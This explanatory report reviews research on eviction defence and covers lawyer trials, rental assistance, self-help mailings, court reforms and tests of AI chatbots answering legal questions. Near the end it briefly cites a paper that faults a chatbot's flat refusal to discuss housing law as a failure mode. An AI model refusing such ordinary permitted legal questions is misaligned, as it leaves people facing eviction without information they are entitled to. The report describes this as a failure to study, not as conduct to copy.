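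In the Housing Court, by contrast, Greiner and colleagues found no significant difference in any outcome they measured. Among tenants who had to move out, those in the group with the offer had an average of 113 days to do so and the others had 82, but chance could explain the difference. Their statistical models put the effect on lost homes between 9 percentage points in one direction and 7 in the other, and the raw comparison has a wider margin of about 14 points either way. The study could therefore have missed a modest benefit. They argue that an office with too few lawyers mostly needs to know about large effects, since a small one may not justify seven times as many hours.

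### An offer of help and its use

All the figures in the table compare offers. Some tenants turn down a lawyer, and some who get no offer find a lawyer elsewhere. If researchers dropped these people or moved them to the other group, selection bias would return, so they compare the groups as the lots formed them. They can then estimate the effect of having the lawyer with a simple division:

$$\text{effect of use} = \frac{\text{effect of the offer}}{\text{share with a lawyer if offered} - \text{share with a lawyer if not offered}}$$

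In the District Court, 93% of tenants offered full representation accepted it, and 4% of those not offered it found it anyway. Dividing the 28-point effect of the offer by the difference between these rates, 0.89, gives an effect of about 31 points for having a lawyer. This estimate assumes that the offer changes outcomes only by giving people a lawyer, and it applies only to people who would have a lawyer if offered one but not otherwise. A funder deciding whether to pay for a programme needs the effect of the offer, but the effect of having a lawyer is more relevant to a client whose lawyer may be replaced by an AI tool.

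People who are offered limited help don't always use it. In the Housing Court study, only 57% of the comparison-group members whose cases reached court used the lawyer for the day, although they had all sought help before and the desk was near the courtrooms. Greiner and colleagues suspect that some didn't understand that they could use it. The legal aid office was sure that people who came back for more help did better than those who didn't. That may be true, but they may also have been better organised or had stronger defences, so comparing the two groups would involve the same selection bias as the old court-file studies.

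Even a legal right to a lawyer does not ensure that a tenant gets one. Washington State guarantees lawyers to poor tenants facing eviction, yet PRB's *Legal Aid for Evicted Tenants Shows Health Benefits* reports that 97% of landlords but only 45% of evicted tenants had one. To get a lawyer, tenants have to find out that help exists and meet the system's demands while under severe stress, according to *No Right to Counsel*, which draws on 970 of the state's eviction cases and on interviews with tenants. Two local rules meant to reduce default judgments were associated with fewer defaults but no measurable increase in the number of tenants with lawyers.

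### Why did the Massachusetts results differ?

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two trials. Two trials with the same true effect would differ this much only about once in a hundred times, by a simple calculation from the shares in the table. But nobody assigned tenants at random to one court or the other, and Greiner and colleagues stress that their comparison between the two is speculative.

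#### What the comparison group received

Unlike tenants in District Court, Housing Court tenants who were not offered full representation could use a lawyer for the day. The most optimistic interpretation is that this limited help was so good that full representation could add nothing. If so, the two-thirds of tenants who lost their homes did so because they had no adequate defence, and legal aid could help many more people by providing limited help, which costs less.

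The table gives some reason to doubt this. Without an offer of full representation, tenants lost their homes about as often in the Housing Court (66%) as in the District Court (62%), and they saved similar amounts of rent. If the lawyer for the day had made a large difference, the Housing Court group should have done better, all else being equal. All else was not equal, but about 90% of District Court landlords had lawyers, compared with around 60% in the Housing Court, which should if anything have made the District Court harder for tenants on their own. The Housing Court stands out instead for how badly tenants did with an offer of full representation.

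A trial in a single court could distinguish between these possibilities by giving some tenants full representation, others brief advice and the rest written information. Greiner and Griffin (2020), in *Testing Unbundled Legal Services in Housing Court*, registered a pilot of such a trial in Albuquerque, New Mexico, where tenants can expect a hearing of about five minutes. They planned to enrol 50 people in 2021, mainly to test whether recruitment and follow-up surveys would work. The registry entry, last updated in January 2026, contains no outcome results. Trials of websites, letters and forms are a separate body of evidence because they test help without any lawyer.

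#### How the offices found their clients

The District Court office wrote to individual tenants soon after their landlords sued. It then enrolled only those whose cases it thought full representation could turn from a loss into a win. The Housing Court office waited for people to call and did not screen them in this way. Its lawyers thought this explained their disappointing result.

Greiner and colleagues are unconvinced, arguing that a group without screening should still contain some cases that a lawyer could rescue, and that those should have produced some difference between the averages. But if a lawyer could save only one home in fifteen, the resulting difference of about 7 percentage points could easily go undetected in a trial of this size. Screening therefore probably explains at least part of the contrast. Letters may also have reached tenants who would never have called an office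 and who had more to gain from a lawyer. Both offices chose their applicants before the draw, so these differences don't bias either trial, but they do mean that the two results describe different kinds of clients.

#### How hard the lawyers fought

The Housing Court lawyers researched the law, requested inspections and negotiated, but avoided confrontation. They filed less than one motion before judgment for every five cases and rarely demanded a jury. Jury trials are harder to schedule, so demanding one can give the tenant more time and put pressure on the landlord. The District Court lawyers filed motions and demanded juries far more often.

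But filing papers can't be all that matters. In the District Court, 74% of tenants without an offer of full representation also demanded a jury, presumably because of the forms they had completed at the clinic. They also filed more motions than the Housing Court's lawyers did, and 62% of them still lost their homes. A jury demand may put little pressure on a landlord who doubts that the tenant can conduct a trial. The group had only 53 people, but its results are a reason not to assume that an AI tool that produces the same documents as a lawyer will get the same results.

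#### How the court worked

In almost every Housing Court case that reached the judge, the parties had first met a "housing specialist", a court employee who investigated the facts, proposed terms and predicted how the judge would rule. If the parties still disagreed, the judge pressed them to settle. Only seven of the 137 cases that went to court had a hearing with evidence. J-PAL's *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States* lists this forceful mediation among the possible reasons full representation added nothing.

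Two older trials point the same way. In research published in 1972, Stapleton and Teitelbaum randomly offered lawyers to young people in two American juvenile courts, which they called Zenith and Gotham. In Zenith, the offer reduced findings of delinquency from 56% to 40%, but in Gotham it had no discernible effect. They attributed the Gotham result to the court's informal, judge-led procedure, in which judges discouraged lawyers from insisting on their clients' rights.

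One judge heard nearly all the Housing Court cases, and lawyers who would soon be back before him with another client had a reason not to annoy him. The court's habits and the lawyers' restraint may therefore be one explanation rather than two. If so, replacing a Housing Court lawyer with an AI tool might do the tenant little harm, but mainly because the lawyer could do so little there.

### Lawyers and rent money in Memphis

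The largest of these trials, Caspi and Rafkin's *Legal Assistance for Evictions* (2024), suggests that a lawyer's effect also depends on money from outside the court. It took place in Memphis, in Shelby County, Tennessee, where 91% of landlords and 5% of tenants in eviction cases have a lawyer. Tennessee law gives tenants few defences if they owe rent. The trial compared 307 tenants whom a local non-profit offered a lawyer with 833 who got almost no help, only an email with basic information about their rights. *Right to Counsel A Memphis Pilot Program Report* (2025) describes the service as full representation in court, including negotiation, motions and a trial if necessary, but not appeals. The programme could take on only 13% of its 2,631 applicants.

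Over the whole trial, having a lawyer reduced the share of tenants with an eviction judgment within 180 days by 22.5 percentage points, from 61%. It also cut the average amount the court ordered tenants to pay by about half, or $1,196. But the lawyers' effect shrank sharply after a large emergency programme that paid tenants' overdue rent closed at the end of 2022, partway through the trial.

In Proof Over Precedent's podcast interview with both economists, *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases* (2026), Caspi says that while rent money was available, 63% of tenants who weren't offered a lawyer had a judgment against them after 180 days, compared with 20% of those who had one. The offer alone reduced judgments by 24 percentage points. After the money ran out, lawyers still delayed judgments in the first month. By 180 days, however, the estimated reduction from having one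 was only 8 points, with a margin of error of about 14, so the effect might have been zero or still quite useful.

The programme ended for everyone at once, so random assignment can't prove that the rent money caused this change. Caspi and Rafkin therefore looked for signs of a connection while the programme was still running. Lawyers raised a tenant's chance of receiving the money by 23.8 percentage points. When Caspi and Rafkin adjusted for who received it, about two-thirds of the lawyers' effect on judgments disappeared. In the interview, Rafkin estimated that rent money explains about half of the change. The evidence for the role of rent money is good but less secure than the evidence for the lawyers' overall effect.

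The lawyers did both legal and administrative work in these cases. They asked the court to postpone hearings, helped tenants apply for rent money and persuaded landlords to drop the case in return for that money. Other research on rental assistance found that the money alone had little effect on evictions. The non-profit also gave about 200 tenants a counsellor, usually a social worker or law student, who coached them but didn't go to court. According to Caspi, this coaching didn't reproduce the lawyers' results, though many of these tenants heard from a counsellor only long after their case.

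An AI tool could probably help a tenant with the application form, but it would not speak for them in court or assure the landlord that the cheque was coming. Caspi accepts that limited help with postponing a hearing might achieve much of this more cheaply, but the trial did not test that.

Rental assistance may also explain some of the disagreement among earlier studies. In a 1990s Manhattan trial, for example, lawyers could also obtain emergency rent payments for their clients. Rafkin estimates that the availability of this assistance accounts for a little over half of the variation in results across eviction studies. That estimate rests on only a handful of studies, and it does not readily explain why two Massachusetts trials at about the same time had such different results. Caspi and Rafkin also mention a California trial with mixed results, but they have doubts about its validity.

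Tenants value lawyers for more than their effect on court judgments. After the rent programme ended, Caspi and Rafkin asked applicants to choose between a lawyer and various sums of cash, and carried out some of the choices. The 227 respondents valued a lawyer at $691 on average, about twice what one cost the programme, and 42% preferred a lawyer to $1,000. Asked why, 63% said a lawyer would reduce stress and 56% said a lawyer could negotiate out of court, while only 39% mentioned fighting the eviction in court. A tenant who loses her lawyer may therefore lose something she values even if the judgment would have been the same.

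### Cities that guarantee a lawyer

Some American cities now promise a lawyer to every eligible tenant facing eviction. Researchers can't randomly choose who gets a lawyer there, so they compare the city with similar places that don't have the programme. In a difference-in-differences study, they measure how much outcomes changed in the city and subtract the change in the comparison area over the same period. This removes the effects of lasting differences between the two places and of shocks that hit both equally. The method fails if something else that affects outcomes changed in only one place.

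*Investigating the Impact of Kansas City's Tenant Right to Counsel Program* (Wang, McMurtry and Han, 2026) uses this method to compare Kansas City with neighbouring municipalities. It finds that the programme made both default judgments and eviction judgments less likely. But the organisations that provide the lawyers still have too few to meet demand.

The effects in New York City were larger than those in Memphis, but New York law also gives tenants more defences. Cassidy and Currie used the gradual introduction of the city's programme to estimate its effects, and Smart Cities Dive reports that they examined 727,703 cases. Tenants who got a lawyer through the programme were 62% less likely to have a judgment for possession against them and 72% less likely to face an eviction warrant, and courts ordered them to pay 85% less. These estimates are for tenants who used a lawyer, not all those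 offered one, so a city that offers lawyers to everyone should expect a smaller change in its overall figures.

Programmes on this scale can also affect people who never go to court. If landlords expect evictions to take longer and cost more, they may raise rents to cover the risk. *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections* (Collinson, Humphries and colleagues, 2024) found that advertised rents in New York rose by $22 to $38 a month within two years of the programme's arrival. A tenant who signs a lease at the higher rent and never faces eviction pays an extra $264 to $456 a year.

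## Does legal self-help work, and for whom?

Most people with a civil case are offered neither full representation nor limited help. Courts and charities have instead given them leaflets, websites, forms and reminders, and trials of those materials are the closest tested precedent for AI self-help. Postcards and text messages have brought more tenants to court, but it is less clear how many kept their homes as a result. A carefully designed website in Arizona made no difference on average and may have harmed some of the tenants who got the link. The evidence is American, and nearly all of it concerns evictions.

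### Seven steps from the problem to the hearing

Someone who handles a case alone has to complete several steps, and failing at an early one usually leads to a default judgment. A text-based tool helps with some steps much more than with others.

| Step | What a text tool can do | What it leaves to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the problem is a legal one | Identify it, if the person describes it | Mentioning it at all |
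| Open the letter | Little, beyond a separate reminder | Facing bad news |
| Understand the letter | Explain terms, deadlines and options | Believing that a response is worth the trouble |
| Fill in the form | Ask questions and draft the text | Supplying the right facts and documents |
| File on time | Send reminders, or file online where the court allows it | Acting before the deadline |
| Attend the hearing | Give the date, place and video link | Time off work, travel, childcare |
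| Argue the case | Prepare a script | Answering the judge and the landlord's lawyer |

If 90% of people get through each of the seven steps, only 48% get through all of them, and a tool that got everyone through the form would raise that to 53%. These rates are hypothetical, and real losses are concentrated at particular steps. In Los Angeles County, more than half of tenants facing eviction in 2023 filed no answer, and about a third of cases ended in default, according to Stanford Report's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court*. Debt defendants in the county's court respond in only 6% of cases, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). In Pierce County, Washington, about a quarter of tenants lose because they file no answer and about 15% because they miss a hearing, according to *From Policy to Practice*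 (von Geldern, 2026).

These counts don't show why people dropped out. Some probably never opened the letter, and others owed the money and saw no point in replying. The papers may also put people off. In *Pleadings in a Pandemic*, the legal scholar Bernal points out that landlords often design the documents that start an eviction, and that documents that should encourage tenants to take part often discourage them.

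### A website for tenants in Arizona

The trial that most resembles today's AI tools took place in Pima County, Arizona, and was over by 2019, about three years before ChatGPT. Bernal and Andy Yuan later published it as *The Limits of Self-Help*. They theorised that some tenants default or settle because they lack information that landlords, usually represented by lawyers, already have. So they sent tenants a link to an eviction website where they could look up their case, explore possible defences, sign up for text reminders and download arguments to use in court. The site could also fill in an answer or a counterclaim for them.

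In Stanford Law School's *Eviction and the Promise of Self-Help Technologies*, Bernal describes how his team tested prototypes with Arizona tenants, worked out the site's logic with housing lawyers from two legal aid organisations and translated everything into Spanish. The site offered some help with almost every step in the table, except opening the letter and speaking in court.

The mailing improved neither attendance nor case outcomes on average. National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* (2025) also reports that the materials made Hispanic tenants more likely to receive a writ of restitution, the order that lets officers remove a tenant. The materials also made tenants of corporate landlords more likely to receive a writ and to owe more rent, and made their landlords less likely to drop the case.

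Bernal and Yuan's explanation starts from the fact that both groups ordinarily did better than other tenants. Without the materials, Hispanic tenants had more of their cases dismissed and received fewer writs. Tenants of corporate landlords were 5 percentage points more likely than others to have their case dismissed, and 6.2 points more likely to have it dismissed through an out-of-court settlement. Many corporate landlords apparently file for eviction to collect rent as well as to remove tenants, so paying or making a deal often ends the case. The website may have persuaded some tenants to fight the eviction instead. If they fought too weakly to win but enough to annoy the landlord, the landlord may have pressed for removal, and the tenants would have lost a probable settlement.

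The story is plausible, but the court records don't show what the landlords were thinking. The result could also be due to chance. When researchers divide a sample into groups and check several outcomes in each, some differences can look significant by luck. If there are no real differences, twenty independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. And if the Hispanic tenants who got no mailing happened to do unusually well, the mailing would look harmful even if it wasn't.

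Descriptions of the results also differ. *Eviction by Design* (Bernal, 2019), the thesis that contains the first version of the trial, reports that treated tenants in general were significantly more likely to owe their landlords more money, and its abstract does not mention Hispanic tenants. Von Geldern describes the later paper more mildly, with Hispanic tenants marginally more likely to take part in their cases and their outcomes slightly worse. Every account reports no average benefit. The harm to Hispanic tenants is better treated as a warning that another trial should check, especially since both versions report some harm and no gain.

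The failure may be partly due to what happened in the courtroom. A tenant in Arizona can get a further trial by raising a factual dispute, for instance by saying that the landlord refused to accept the rent. But James Daube, a legal aid lawyer, told the Arizona Daily Star that tenants without lawyers present facts with "absolutely no bearing on the case". He also said the court often treats a tenant's failure to contradict the landlord as an admission. Downloaded arguments help only tenants who can tell which ones fit their situation.

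### A postcard about a free lawyer

A much simpler mailing did change tenants' behaviour. In early 2025, von Geldern worked with Tacomaprobono, the main provider of free eviction lawyers in Pierce County, on a postcard for tenants with an upcoming first hearing. It carried the organisation's logo, an instruction to attend, information about free legal help and a message that the reader deserved a chance to defend herself. It contained no legal argument, and it omitted the hearing date because dates could change.

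The trial covered 712 hearings. Von Geldern's team drew lots five or six working days before each one, then posted the cards the same day. Attendance was 60.3% among households that got a postcard and 52.0% among those that did not, so about twelve postcards brought one more household to court. The effect became less certain at each later stage:

| Outcome | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
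|---|---|---|
| Attended the hearing | 1.38 | 1.02 to 1.87 |
| Screened for a free lawyer | 1.36 | 0.99 to 1.86 |
| Court appointed a lawyer | 1.29 | 0.94 to 1.75 |
| Case dismissed | 1.24 | 0.91 to 1.68 |
| Eviction judgment | 0.85 | 0.62 to 1.15 |
| Had to move out under a judgment or agreement | 0.89 | 0.65 to 1.21 |

An odds ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common among households with a postcard. If the interval includes 1, chance could explain the difference. Every estimate is in the tenants' favour, but only the one for attendance is clearly distinguishable from no effect.

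Attending may still have helped tenants. If it prevented an eviction for half of those the postcard brought in, eight more attendances per 100 hearings would mean four fewer evictions per 100. A trial with about 350 hearings in each group could easily miss an effect of that size, because its margin of error is up to 7 points either way. Von Geldern did find that money judgments were 16.7% lower with a postcard, a difference of about $1,887. But that comparison covers only the 235 cases with a money judgment and is one of many he made, so it deserves less weight than the attendance result.

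Access to lawyers seems the most likely reason the postcard worked when the website had not. Von Geldern suggests that tenants see little value in defending themselves alone. In Arizona, few could expect a lawyer, while in Pierce County an eligible tenant who came to the hearing had a good chance of getting one. But the two trials also differed in their timing, materials and courts. Most people in the Washington cases attended by video, which makes attending much easier. The postcard also combined a reminder, encouragement, an offer of help and a familiar name, and the trial could not separate their effects.

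The postcard came too late for tenants who had already lost because they hadn't responded to the summons. Landlords in Pierce County usually deliver the summons before they file the case with the court. By the time a public record exists and a charity can find the tenant's name, the deadline to respond has typically passed. *No Right to Counsel* reports that a written response strongly predicts whether a tenant gets a lawyer, so help at this early stage may matter, though organised tenants may just be more likely to manage both.

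### What is it worth to turn up?

The value of attending court depends on what happens there. In Philadelphia, tenants have had to reach a downtown court by 8:45 in the morning or lose by default. Because of the court's practices, some who arrive late have their cases resolved there anyway, more or less by chance. *Essays in Housing and Urban Economics* (Bi, 2025) used this to estimate the effect of appearing. Of tenants who don't appear, 99% are formally evicted. Appearing lowered the chance of formal eviction by 23 percentage points and gave tenants 15 more days in their homes after judgment, on top of an average of 21, but did not reduce what they owed.

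The 23 points are close to the effect of having a lawyer in the Memphis trial, although the courts and the outcomes differ. Bi concludes that reducing defaults may help tenants as much as guaranteeing them lawyers, which costs more. Some tenants won their cases, and others negotiated agreements that let them stay if they paid.

Her next experiment tests text messages. Its registered design, *Tenant information frictions and default judgments in eviction court* (Bi, 2026), divides tenants into three groups, with 1,500 filings planned for each. The first group gets no texts. The second gets the hearing's date, time and place and an explanation of what counts as appearing. The third gets the same information plus a message that tenants who appear do better on average. The texts go out 14, 7, 3 and 1 days before the hearing. Unlike the Washington postcard, this design can separate tenants who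 don't know about the hearing from those who know but see no reason to go.

In the preliminary results, Bi attributes up to 30% of default judgments to a lack of information. With the texts, more tenants appeared in court and landlords withdrew more cases. Among the cases that landlords did not withdraw, the texts reduced formal evictions within 30 days but did not change the amount owed. By her estimate, appearing in court cuts the risk of eviction within 30 days by 62 percentage points, from 96%. Part of that drop is probably delay, because her estimate without the 30-day limit is much smaller. Leaving out withdrawn cases is also a problem, because the tenants left in each group are not strictly comparable if the texts changed which cases landlords withdrew.

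Even if the 30% figure is accurate, missing information does not explain most defaults. Distance from the court explains some of the rest. In *Longer trips to court cause evictions*, Hoffman and Strezhnev (2023) found that a longer trip to the Philadelphia court makes tenants more likely to lose by default.

### Would a chatbot have done better?

Defenders of AI can reply that the Arizona website followed fixed logic, while a chatbot can respond to whatever a tenant tells it. This reply is strong at some steps. A chatbot can ask what happened to the rent money, pick out the one fact in a long story that amounts to a defence, and help the tenant rehearse what she will say to the judge. Daube's clients seem to have needed exactly this help. But the chatbot has to be right about the law, and a wrong answer in conversation may be harder to spot than one in a leaflet.

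The reply is weaker at the steps where most people drop out. Bernal and Yuan measured the effect of sending a link, and better software doesn't help a tenant who never opens the link. Attendance did not rise with the Arizona site, which already filled in answers automatically and offered reminders, but it did rise with the Washington postcard, which did no legal work. A chatbot can supply information and some encouragement, but not a lawyer at the hearing, and the prospect of having one may have made attending seem worthwhile.

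People who ask a chatbot about an eviction have already noticed the problem and decided to act. They may gain more from self-help than people who receive unrequested mailings. But they are also less likely to be among the defendants who never respond, so AI could help its users a lot while barely lowering the default rate.

AI may also have an advantage in timing. Researchers interviewed in Proof Over Precedent's *Can Texts Help Secure Housing and Avoid Evictions?* are piloting messages about tenants' rights before a landlord sues, because there is little time to help once a case exists. A general chatbot could give a tenant the same information at that stage, as ChatGPT did in Arbel's mould query, without a charity having to find her first.

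If Bernal and Yuan are right about the harm, however, a more persuasive tool could make it worse. A chatbot that convinces a tenant of her rights may lead her to reject a payment plan and face the landlord's lawyer alone. A better one would explain when a deal is the safer choice. Trials are needed to show which of these chatbots do in practice, but they remain rare. In *A Research Agenda for Justice Technology*, Tashea (2026) reviewed two decades of research and found plenty on design and usability but very little on whether users ended up better off. Reminders were among the few tools with promising results.

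### Making the court simpler

The approaches described so far try to equip people for a difficult procedure. David Freeman Engstrom of Stanford Law School instead puts much of the blame on the courts, for "procedures built by lawyers for lawyers", as he told Stanford Report. Similarly, most of the burdens that 23 Washington tenants described in Von Geldern's interviews came from the eviction process itself rather than from the programme that offered them lawyers. On this view, abolishing an unnecessary form is better than using an AI tool to guide people through it.

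Court reforms studied so far have had mixed results. Tashea reports that when courts moved hearings online during the pandemic, fewer people defaulted, but those without lawyers found the system harder to navigate. Estes (2026), in *Essays on Law and Economics*, found that changing the number of eviction courts in Los Angeles County had limited effects. Von Geldern, who also analysed 8,234 Pierce County cases, found signs that lighter paperwork requirements did little to increase participation. Most of these changes were modest, however. A tenant still had to understand the papers, respond and argue against a professional, so the results offer little evidence about what a thorough simplification would do.

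*Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court* (Bernal and Caspi, 2026) describes a larger trial now running in Los Angeles, registered with a planned 20,000 eviction cases from April to September 2026. The clerk assigns case numbers in sequence, and the last digit decides which of ten versions a tenant gets. Some tenants get the current notice and others get a redesigned one, with or without a link to their case documents and to an online tool for filing an answer. Half of all tenants also get text reminders.

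The main outcomes are whether the tenant files an answer, loses by default, gets a lawyer or has the case dismissed, and whether the court issues an eviction writ. Bernal and Caspi also hope to use credit records to follow tenants' finances and mobile phone locations to follow their moves. This data would help show whether tenants are better off, which court files alone cannot do. The registry entry, last updated in April 2026, contains no results.

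About 40% of tenants file an answer under the current notice. The trial can reliably detect a rise in that share of 3.1 percentage points from the new notice, the document link or the filing tool, and of 1.9 points from text reminders. Effects on evictions will be harder to detect. If a better notice leads 4 more tenants in every 100 to answer, and answering prevents one of those four evictions, the eviction rate falls by one percentage point. Even with 20,000 cases, the trial could miss a drop that small, although in a court this large it would mean many more tenants keeping their homes.

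#### Checking the case when nobody responds

Courts can also protect people who never respond. Debt cases are the obvious place to start because so many defendants default. In Philadelphia, about half of debt collectors' cases end in default, according to the Sheller Center for Social Justice's *New report identifies practical steps courts can take to reduce default judgments* (2023). The report behind that figure, *Six Practical Ways Courts Can Reduce Default Judgments in Debt Collection Cases* (Karbeling and Hemmons, 2023), recommends text reminders, clearer forms, easier hearings and a compliance checklist, but does not test them.

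California law requires courts to check a debt buyer's evidence before granting a default judgment. The Los Angeles court receives up to 30,000 such requests a year, and its attorneys have about four minutes to review each one. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4% they found a defect that should have prevented judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. In 10% the court should have awarded less, and in 32% the debt buyer should have had to correct its papers first. At the 4% rate, more than a thousand defendants a year may lose cases that the court should have rejected.

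With the court's help, Worledge and colleagues built an AI tool called the Default Assistant. It checks filings against the legal requirements and highlights the passages behind each recommendation, and a member of the court's staff makes the decision. In a controlled test with 66 law students, those using the tool were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. The gains were largest when the reviewer had to search many documents. The students had more time than court staff do, so the benefit could be larger in practice, but a hurried attorney might accept the tool's mistakes more readily. Stanford Report describes plans to evaluate the tool in the court.

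Unlike a website or a chatbot, this use of AI requires nothing from the defendant, so someone who never opened the summons benefits as much as someone who read it. But the tool has access only to what the debt buyer has filed. If the defendant has already paid, or the debt belongs to someone else with the same name, the papers may still look in order, and the court will find out only if she responds.

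## How reliable are AI answers to ordinary people's legal questions?

The best current AI models answer questions about the law fairly well. In 2026, one correctly answered nine in ten multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. The models do much worse when users leave out a fact that would decide their case, because the models seldom prompt them for it. People without legal training often leave out such facts. Researchers have tested models' legal knowledge far more often than their handling of missing facts, and have hardly ever compared AI with the human advisers poor people can reach.

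### Four ways an answer can fail

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot what to do about an eviction summons. The chatbot may misstate the law. It may give a rule from another state, or one that the legislature has since changed. It may explain her best defence correctly but omit the deadline for filing it. Or, if she doesn't mention that the landlord refused her cheque, it may give sound advice about unpaid rent that doesn't address her actual problem.

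A housing lawyer who reads an AI's answer to a tenant will probably spot a misstatement or a missing deadline. She can recognise law from the wrong place or year only if she also knows where and when the case arose. If the tenant described the problem badly, the advice can look correct until someone asks the tenant another question, so a test that compares answers with a key won't detect the error.

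*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating and who reads that tenants "generally" have 30 days to file a claim. The answer presents the deadline as universal and doesn't name a state, statute or court. The paper also faults a flat refusal to discuss housing law. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *AI & Access to Justice Initiative* collects reports of bad AI answers, and its list of errors includes invented organisations and hotlines. A false phone number may harm someone in a hurry as much as a false statute would.

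### Where the answer comes from

A general chatbot runs on a language model, which a company trains to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, and then trains further on people's ratings of its answers. The model composes a reply piece by piece from the patterns it learned in training. It will probably do best on law that many people have written about. Unless it can search the web, it looks nothing up, so its answers can't reflect later changes in the law.

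*LLMs & Legal Aid* (Kuk and Harasta, 2025) describes a retrieval tool, which searches a collection of legal texts before answering a question. Frank Bold, a Czech group that runs both a law firm and a free legal advice centre, offered it to the public from May to July 2023. The tool compared each question with Frank Bold's own guides and articles, and later with selected statutes, and picked out the most similar passages. It put these passages and the question into a single prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the answer. The tool then added links to related articles.

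Retrieval helps with local rules and recent changes if someone keeps the collection up to date. But the search can miss the right passage, especially if a tenant and the statute use different words for the same thing. The model can also cite a real case for something the court never decided, and a reader who checks only that the case exists won't catch the error. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) calls this "misgrounding".

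The difference between the two types of tool is shrinking as general models learn to use the web. Tan and Benyekhlef (2025), in *LegalWebAgent*, gave three models a browser and 15 tasks that a person in Quebec might face. All three correctly answered the questions about rights, including one from a tenant whose landlord had raised the rent without notice. Each completed 12 or 13 of the tasks and had the most trouble with court-case searches that needed several filters. The test was very small, but newer models have since replaced the ones it used.

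### Tests of legal knowledge

Early tests gave chatbots a poor reputation, which current models only partly deserve. The Open University's free law clinic put six typical client questions to ChatGPT 3.5 and three other chatbots, and found the answers "not always reliable or accurate", according to Stuff (2024). In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) tested the leading models of late 2024 on 100 problems that people had posted on Reddit about housing, work, family, crime and traffic. They asked for the relevant law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney, and two qualified lawyers checked the 900 answers. The rate of false or inaccurate summaries differed significantly between the cities. Those rates are now out of date, but newer tests also find large differences between places and products.

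*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice and 737 free-text questions. On the multiple-choice questions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90.5% right, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 86.9% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 85.9%. On the free-text questions, the same models scored 0.43 to 0.45 out of 1 on an automatic measure of correctness. Such scores also fall when a correct answer contains points that the reference answer lacks, so they don't show that most of the answers were wrong. But a person with a legal problem has no list of options to choose from, so the multiple-choice results probably overstate how reliable the models are in use.

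In 2025, the British consumer organisation Which? ran a test closer to ordinary use. It asked six AI tools 40 common questions about money, law, health, consumer rights and travel, and had its own experts grade the answers. Perplexity, an AI search tool, scored highest. Which? considered the tools very useful for basic research but found some advice that could be costly to follow. The overall score covers much more than law and combines accuracy with qualities such as clarity, so it doesn't show how often the tools get legal questions wrong.

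Answering a single question is also easier for AI than completing a whole piece of legal work. Zhang and colleagues report that in October 2026 the leading model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks in the Legal Agent Benchmark, which consists of long, multi-step assignments.

### Law from the wrong place or year

People often don't say where they live when they ask a legal question. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short phrases such as "legal protections against discrimination", in English and in Chinese, without naming a country. When they told the models to give a single answer, 74.5% of the English answers used American rules and 53.3% of the Chinese answers used Chinese rules. American and Chinese models followed the same pattern.

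Without that instruction, English answers often stayed general or compared several countries, so the test exaggerates how often an ordinary user would get the wrong country's law. The phrases were also much shorter than most real questions. But the error still matters for immigrants, because a tenant in Chicago who asks in Chinese may get an answer about her rights under Chinese law. A chatbot could avoid most of these mistakes by asking where the user lives.

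Old law is harder for a user to guard against, because she can't warn the chatbot about a change she hasn't heard of. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, wrote 60 test cases on Indian contract law, including rules that the legislature had amended on when a court must order someone to carry out a contract. They counted the answers that were wrong but confident:

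| Tool | Confident errors | Number of the 60 cases |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 6.7% | 4 |
| Perplexity | 15.0% | 9 |
| Meta AI | 31.7% | 19 |

Meta AI often applied the old rules, yet its average self-rated confidence was 9.1 out of 10. Chance could explain the difference between ChatGPT and Perplexity in a test of this size, but not the one between ChatGPT and Meta AI. These error rates are among the most recent for products the public uses. The questions were deliberately difficult, so the rates shouldn't be applied to routine questions about a deposit or a payslip.

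### The facts people leave out

In Frank Bold's experiment, where people were free to ask anything, users stated no facts about their own situation in 70% of the 3,847 questions. Half the questions were 117 characters or shorter, and a few were a single word, such as "rent" or "divorce". Kuk and Harasta had GPT-4o sort the questions and didn't check the results, so the percentages are approximate. About 65% of the questions asked only for information about the law, which a chatbot can often give without personal facts. But 35% asked what to do, and good advice usually depends on the facts of the user's situation.

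Unlike the Czech tool, current chatbots can ask users for missing facts. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese study, tested whether they do. First, 16 undergraduates, some of them law students, read about a real case for two minutes and then wrote a request for advice from memory. The law students included 86.6% of the facts that mattered to the dispute, and the others included 68.1%. When the researchers gave three advanced models requests that lacked essential facts, the models explicitly pointed out the gap in only 4% to 7% of their answers. In more than a third, they went straight to predicting the verdict.

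For the main test, the team turned 432 Chinese civil judgments into pairs of consultations, one complete and one missing the crucial facts. The models had to predict whether the court had granted each claim fully, partly or not at all. A score of 0 means agreement with the court no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Mistaking a win for a loss lowers the score more than mistaking it for a partial win.

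| Model | Facts missing | Facts missing, but the model may ask | All facts given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

These models had instructions to ask questions when they needed to, but asking recovered only a quarter to two-fifths of the performance they lost because facts were missing. In a further experiment, Claude's score rose to 0.56 when its questions drew out the crucial facts, but fell to 0.39, below its score without any questions, when they didn't. In 26% of cases, Claude failed to produce a useful question in two attempts, even when the team required it to ask one.

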